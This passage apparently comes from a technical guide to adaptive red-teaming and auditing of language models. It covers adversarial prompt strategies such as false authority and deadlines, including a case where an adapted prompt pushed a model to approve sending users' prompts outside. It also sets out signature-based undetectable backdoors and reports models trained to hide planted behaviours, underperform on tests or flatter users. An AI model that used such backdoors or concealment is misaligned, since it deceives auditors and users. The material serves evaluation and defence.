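1. **Stop the search and fix the rules.** Write down the definition of the behaviour, the judge's instructions, the number of inputs tried, the candidates and the result that will count as a pass.
2. **Read the transcripts.** Have a person confirm that each candidate's hits really show the behaviour.
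3. **Resample on the real target.** Take about 20 fresh responses per candidate and drop those that fall below the chosen threshold.
4. **Measure the rate.** Take at least 100 further responses for each survivor and report the rate from this batch alone. At a true rate of 40%, the standard error will be about 5 percentage points.
5. **Change the wording.** Run about ten paraphrases from another writer and report every result, including the failures.
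6. **Change the content.** Alter one feature at a time to find out which ones matter, then write new prompts from the resulting description and check that they trigger the behaviour too.
7. **Change the model.** Run the prompts on neighbouring checkpoints, then on other models if the cause is still unclear.
8. **Make the scenario more realistic.** Remove obvious signs of a test, use real materials where possible, and compare the rates.
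9. **Check any repair with new searches.** Sample fresh responses from both the old and the repaired model, repeat the original search on the repaired one, and then run a held-out searcher. Give each search the same number of attempts before and after the repair.

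## Measuring the gain over fixed tests and deciding when to stop

Verification reduces the list of hits to the real behaviours. To learn whether adaptive search was worth the money, a tester has to compare those behaviours with what a fixed test set would have found for the same spending.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Many comparisons give both methods the same number of target queries. That leaves out the cost of writing prompts, training the searcher, judging responses and having people check the hits. These invented figures show how much the omission can matter:

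| | Fixed prompts | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Target and judge calls | $200 | $200 |
| Writing new prompts | $0 | $200 |
| Training the searcher | $0 | $1,000 |
| Hits | 20 | 600 |
| Human checking, at $5 per hit | $100 | $3,000 |
| Total cost | $300 | $4,400 |
| Distinct verified behaviours | 8 | 20 |
| Cost per verified behaviour | $37.50 | $220 |

The search did 30 times as well as the fixed prompts on hits, but it found only 2.5 times as many distinct behaviours, and each one cost almost six times as much. Grouping similar hits and checking 100 of them instead of 600 would lower the cost to $95 per behaviour. Using the same searcher on ten models would also spread the training cost, lowering the total to $50 per behaviour. The search could be worth the money even at $220 per behaviour, because it finds behaviours that replaying the fixed prompts would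 never reveal.

The number of tests to the first hit is a useful measure for a tester who needs only one example, but it varies a lot by chance. If two runs sample at random with the same low hit rate, there is about a 50% chance that one needs at least three times as many tests as the other. A fair comparison therefore needs many runs of each method. It should also count the runs that never got a hit, since averaging only the successful runs makes an unreliable method look fast.

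The measured gain from a search can depend heavily on what is counted. Suppose a million prompts cover 1,000 equally common subjects. Half the prompts in one subject trigger a behaviour, and no other prompts do. Random sampling takes about 2,000 tests to get its first hit and 20,000 to get ten. A search that starts at random and stays with the subject once it gets a hit also needs about 2,000 tests for the first, but only 18 more for the next nine. It therefore reaches the tenth hit ten times as fast as random sampling, although it is no faster to the first. It also finds no more distinct behaviours, because all ten hits show the same one.

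The fixed test also needs good prompts, so a fair baseline uses the same prompt writer and instructions but gives the writer no test results to learn from. The search over kinds of query came close to this by drawing its baseline categories from the same generator. A fair baseline matters because an improvement may not come from choosing inputs adaptively. Most of ProEval's improvement in estimating averages, for example, came from other models' results rather than its choice of questions.

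### How much better than replay: the CART results

*CART*, a Microsoft Research project from September 2026, compared adaptive search with replaying stored prompts on seven current models. In each round of adaptive search, the system picks a risk category and one of 12 strategies, such as adding time pressure or false authority. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes a prompt, the target responds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judges the response. The replay baseline sends the stored prompts to the target unchanged and uses the same judge.

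The system chooses many of its categories by Thompson sampling. For each category, it draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, which describes the plausible failure rates after f failures in n tests. It then tests the category with the highest draw. A category with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is still sometimes chosen.

The adaptive search produced a higher failure rate and average risk score than replay for every target with a baseline. For GLM-5.2, the failure rate on 760 harm-benchmark cases rose by 15 percentage points. On tasks for tool-using agents, replay found almost no failures and the search found many.

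The results for individual abilities are less uniform. The next table gives average risk scores on the harm-benchmark cases for the three abilities that both methods tested on all seven models. Scores range from 0, for a response with no failure, to 5. Each cell gives the search's score first, then replay's.

| Target | Domain judgement | Following instructions | Use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.07 / 0.53 | 2.85 / 1.41 | 1.19 / 0.31 |
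| Grok 4.3 | 0.99 / 0.35 | 1.22 / 0.39 | 1.15 / 1.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.45 | 1.17 / 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.06 / 0.17 | 1.60 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.01 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.87 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.52 | 0.00 / 0.12 |

The search scored higher in 13 of the 21 cells and lower in 8. Some of its overall advantage therefore comes from testing different subjects from the stored prompts. It found high failure rates for false claims about the model's own identity, hallucination and needless refusal, and some of its lowest for jailbreaks, which most of the stored prompts were about. A longer fixed list that also covered the first three subjects might have found many of the same failures.

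The search also used stronger prompts. One stored prompt asks whether to approve a plugin update that would send users' full prompts to an outside service, and the target rejected the update. The adapted version adds a deadline, claims that the legal team has agreed, allows only a single row of data as the answer and says "Verdict must be APPROVE". The target then approved the update. This approval is a real weakness, but the prompt dictated the answer, and someone could have included this prompt in a fixed list of tests.

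A further experiment kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and let each of the seven models take a turn as prompt writer and as judge, starting from 76 cases based mainly on published threat frameworks:

| Prompt writer | Average failure rate | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7% to 77.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3% to 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7% to 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0% to 28.8% |
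| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7% to 27.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3% to 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.7% | 8.1% to 22.0% |
| None (replay) | 2.9% | 0% to 5.5% |

All seven writers had the same feedback loop, yet the best found more than four times as many failures as the worst. The choice of writer explained 73.9% of the variation between runs, and the choice of judge explained 5.6%. With the pairing from the main experiments (Claude writing and Gemini judging), the failure rate was 9.7% for the search and 4.1% for replay. There were so few stored prompts that the replay rate represents only about three failures, so chance could explain the gap.

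There is little sign that the search kept improving as it learned. With GPT-5.5 as the writer, the average failure rate was 57.7% after 225 tests and 57.8% after 285, so the last 60 tests failed about 58% of the time. A rule that forces each new prompt to differ from recent ones may have offset some of the learning.

The design therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adaptivity. It shows that a capable model with a library of strategies finds far more failures than stored prompts do, but it lacks a control in which the same model writes tests with the same strategies without seeing the results. In the study of meeting assistants, which had a similar control, feedback raised the failure rate from 4.5% to 7.1%. *CART* acknowledges that its results don't separate the contribution of each component, and proposes a comparison with fixed and randomly expanded test sets on equal budgets. Those budgets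 would have to include the calls used to write tests, because each adaptive test takes three model calls and each replayed prompt takes two.

### When adaptivity cannot help

Suppose exactly one of N inputs triggers a behaviour, each is equally likely to be the trigger, and the responses to the others give no clue. Every test before the trigger is found then has the same result, which gives the search no information for choosing the next input, so it could just as well follow a list written beforehand. The trigger is equally likely to be anywhere on that list, so finding it takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average, or about 500,000 for a million inputs. Random sampling that may repeat an input takes N tests on average. The most any strategy can gain over such sampling is a factor of two, and that gain comes entirely from not repeating inputs.

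Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a more general version. If each input is a trigger with probability ε, and earlier results give no information about whether the next input is one, then m tests find a trigger with probability at most m × ε, however the tester chooses them. If ε is 1 in 100,000, a thousand tests have at most a 1% chance of finding a trigger.

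The proof depends on scattering the triggers at random. Failures of real models tend to cluster by subject, language or format, and a search can exploit these clusters after its first hit. A graded score or results from earlier models can help even before the first hit. Srivastava also shows that scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. They can be rare in tests and common in use only if whoever supplies the real inputs has information that the tester lacks, an advantage that cryptography can provide.

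### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone control a model's output if they know a secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

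Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

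A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, although anyone with the key can produce many. Earlier tests don't help guide an adaptive search, because an almost valid signature produces the same result as a random string.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The proof also limits the tester to polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time can't grow too quickly with the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time could try every input.

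White-box access doesn't always help either. For a simpler kind of model, built on random Fourier features, the attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even a tester who sees every weight and all the training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor, assuming certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar result holds for small networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

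These theorems show that no efficient black-box search can certify that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor. They are about classifiers whose trainer wants to deceive the tester, so they don't show that accidental failures of language models are equally hard to find. The white-box results also don't cover networks trained in the usual way, by adjusting every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on detection, such as verifying the training process or adding random noise to each input. The noise works only if it is larger than the attacker's changes to the input.

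### Testing the searcher on planted behaviours

A tester can measure a searcher's skill by giving it models with hidden behaviours that the tester already knows and counting how many it finds. Researchers call this an auditing game when the searchers don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In another game that year, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

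Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a benchmark, *AuditBench*, made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

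The searcher, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, 35.5% of runs succeeded. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write a varied batch of text openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format.

Much of the improvement came from generating the varied batch automatically. When the agent had to write the openings itself, its success rate was no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool. Too little variety in the inputs can limit a search even when it adapts well to results.

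The success rate also depended on how the team had trained the target model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. A searcher's score on one group could therefore poorly predict its performance on another, and nobody knows which group most resembles a new commercial model.

Different searchers also found different behaviours. The default agent detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Giving it transcripts from Petri, the exploratory auditing tool, changed these figures to 37 and 41. With the transcripts, the agent tended to follow Petri's leads instead of exploring for itself, and questioned the target only about a third as often.

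Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural behaviour may have more diffuse causes. The searcher also knows there is something to find and gets ten guesses. Some planted behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations, unlike a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

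In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural failures, most of which don't come with training that teaches the model to hide them. The scoring can also be too strict, because a searcher gets no credit for reporting a real fault in the original Llama model.

A low score can also mean that the planting didn't work well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the benchmark with a test fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. If the other six had shown no trace of their behaviours, even a perfect searcher would have found only 54% of the planted behaviours.

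Natural failures that people have already found can provide a second check. Sheahan tested AI judges this way, on a mix of real conversations and human red teaming with both harmless and problematic replies. To test a search method, a tester could run it on an old checkpoint, hide the complaints that users later made about that checkpoint, and count how many of those faults the search finds. Running it on an old OpenAI checkpoint would show whether it could have found the goblins. This check still favours the kinds of failure that people notice.

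Small calibration sets give only rough estimates. If a searcher recovers 12 of 20 planted behaviours, the 95% interval for its recovery rate runs from about 36% to 81%, and this interval applies only to behaviours like the planted ones.

### Estimating what remains with Good–Turing

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. Another is to stop when discoveries become too slow or too expensive. Researchers in software fuzzing, which tests programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, have studied such rules closely. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a run reaches fewer than ten new branches of a program's code in 15 minutes. Similarly, a tester of language models who spends $2,000 on 1,000 tests and finds two new verified behaviours has paid $1,000 for each, and can decide whether a third is worth it.

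To predict future discoveries, the tester can count the behaviours that have appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, whose work on the German navy's Enigma cipher features in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, developed the estimate

chance that the next test shows a new behaviour ≈ f_1 / n

where f_1 is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of independent tests. If 12 behaviours have each appeared once in 2,000 tests, the chance is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

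If a behaviour appears with probability p in each test, the chance that n tests miss it and the next one shows it is p × (1 − p)^n. The chance that exactly one of n tests shows it is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Dividing the second by n gives almost exactly the first. Summing over all behaviours, including those nobody has seen, gives the formula, which needs no assumption about how many behaviours exist or how common they are.

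The 0.6% is a total, and it doesn't show how many behaviours remain or how serious they are. There could be 60 that each occur once in 10,000 tests, or 6,000 that each occur once in a million. The 0.6% is also uncertain, because a count of 12 could easily have been 7 or 18 by chance.

This variability makes the estimate risky in small samples. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which applies the estimate to a clustering algorithm, warns that it can lead to stopping too early. If 20 tests show two behaviours ten times each, f_1 is 0 and the estimate is 0%, although the tests could easily have missed many others.

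The estimate is also 0% when a search has found nothing. Fuzzing researchers deal with this by counting a broader class of events. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats testing as the discovery of species, where a species might be a path through the program rather than a bug. A new bug usually means the program did something new, so the chance of reaching new code serves as an upper bound on the chance of finding a new bug. Someone testing a language model could similarly count new kinds of response, including harmless ones. The bound holds only if the categories are fine enough that every new misbehaviour would count as a new kind.

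One test can also reveal several new things, which makes the estimate too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a long section of code for the first time. The number of code elements seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021, so the Good–Turing estimate rises to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen exactly once, which gives 3/100, or 3%. Likewise, if the 12 behaviours in the earlier example came from only nine conversations, the better estimate is 9/2,000, or 0.45%.

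The correction can save hours of testing. In trials on the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. A tester using the corrected estimate would have stopped after seven minutes, and one using the ordinary estimate after nearly six hours.

### Why adaptive sampling biases the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that the chance of producing each behaviour stays the same from test to test. An adaptive search changes those chances on purpose.

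Suppose the 2,000 tests in the example were independent, and the searcher now tries five variations on each of the 12 prompts that revealed a behaviour. If each behaviour appears again at least once, f_1 falls to 0, and the estimate after 2,060 tests drops from 0.6% to 0%. But the 60 extra tests provided no information about behaviours that haven't been seen.

Adaptation can also make undiscovered behaviours easier to reach. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes altered copies of it, much as an evolutionary search keeps successful prompts. Each success can bring the fuzzer closer to a bug that was almost out of reach. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for independent tests substantially understate the remaining risk, and that an engineer who relies on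 them might need to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

Existing corrections for the bias are still crude. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for greybox fuzzing on eight programs. One was typically about 2,600 times too low. The other two, which average a separate estimate for each saved input, were typically about 70 and 33 times too high. Overestimates are safer because they lead to extra testing instead of false confidence.

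A tester can avoid the problem by running a separate set of tests in which nothing adapts. After the search slows down, the tester freezes the searcher and draws 2,000 new prompts from it independently, clearing its record before each one. Good–Turing applied to those prompts estimates the chance that the next prompt from the frozen searcher would show a behaviour absent from the new sample. For deciding whether to continue, it is more useful to count only behaviours that the earlier search also missed. If such behaviours keep turning up, it is too early to stop. If none do, the frozen searcher has little left to find, although a different searcher might still find more.

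### What a search that finds nothing shows

A clean result shows that one searcher, with a stated budget, judge and set of allowed inputs, didn't find the behaviour. The more often the searcher finds such behaviours when they exist, the more reassuring that result is.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the searcher recovers 58% of comparable planted ones. If the searcher finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.42/(0.42 + 1), or about 30%. With a recovery rate of 22%, as in the hardest group of planted models, the chance falls only to 44%. These figures assume that the searcher never reports a behaviour that isn't there.

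Repeating the same search may add little, while giving the searcher a different tool can help far more. On one group of models in *AuditBench*, the default agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, there is a 52% chance that ten more runs would all miss it. When the agent had a tool that forces the target model to start its reply with one of a varied batch of automatically written openings, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

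If a search finds no failures, a tester with money left could also spend it on more responses to the prompts that most resemble known failures, using a ranking like the one in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*.

The rule of three doesn't apply to an adaptive search that found nothing, however long it ran. So a tester who needs an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs in real use has to test a separate random sample of real inputs.
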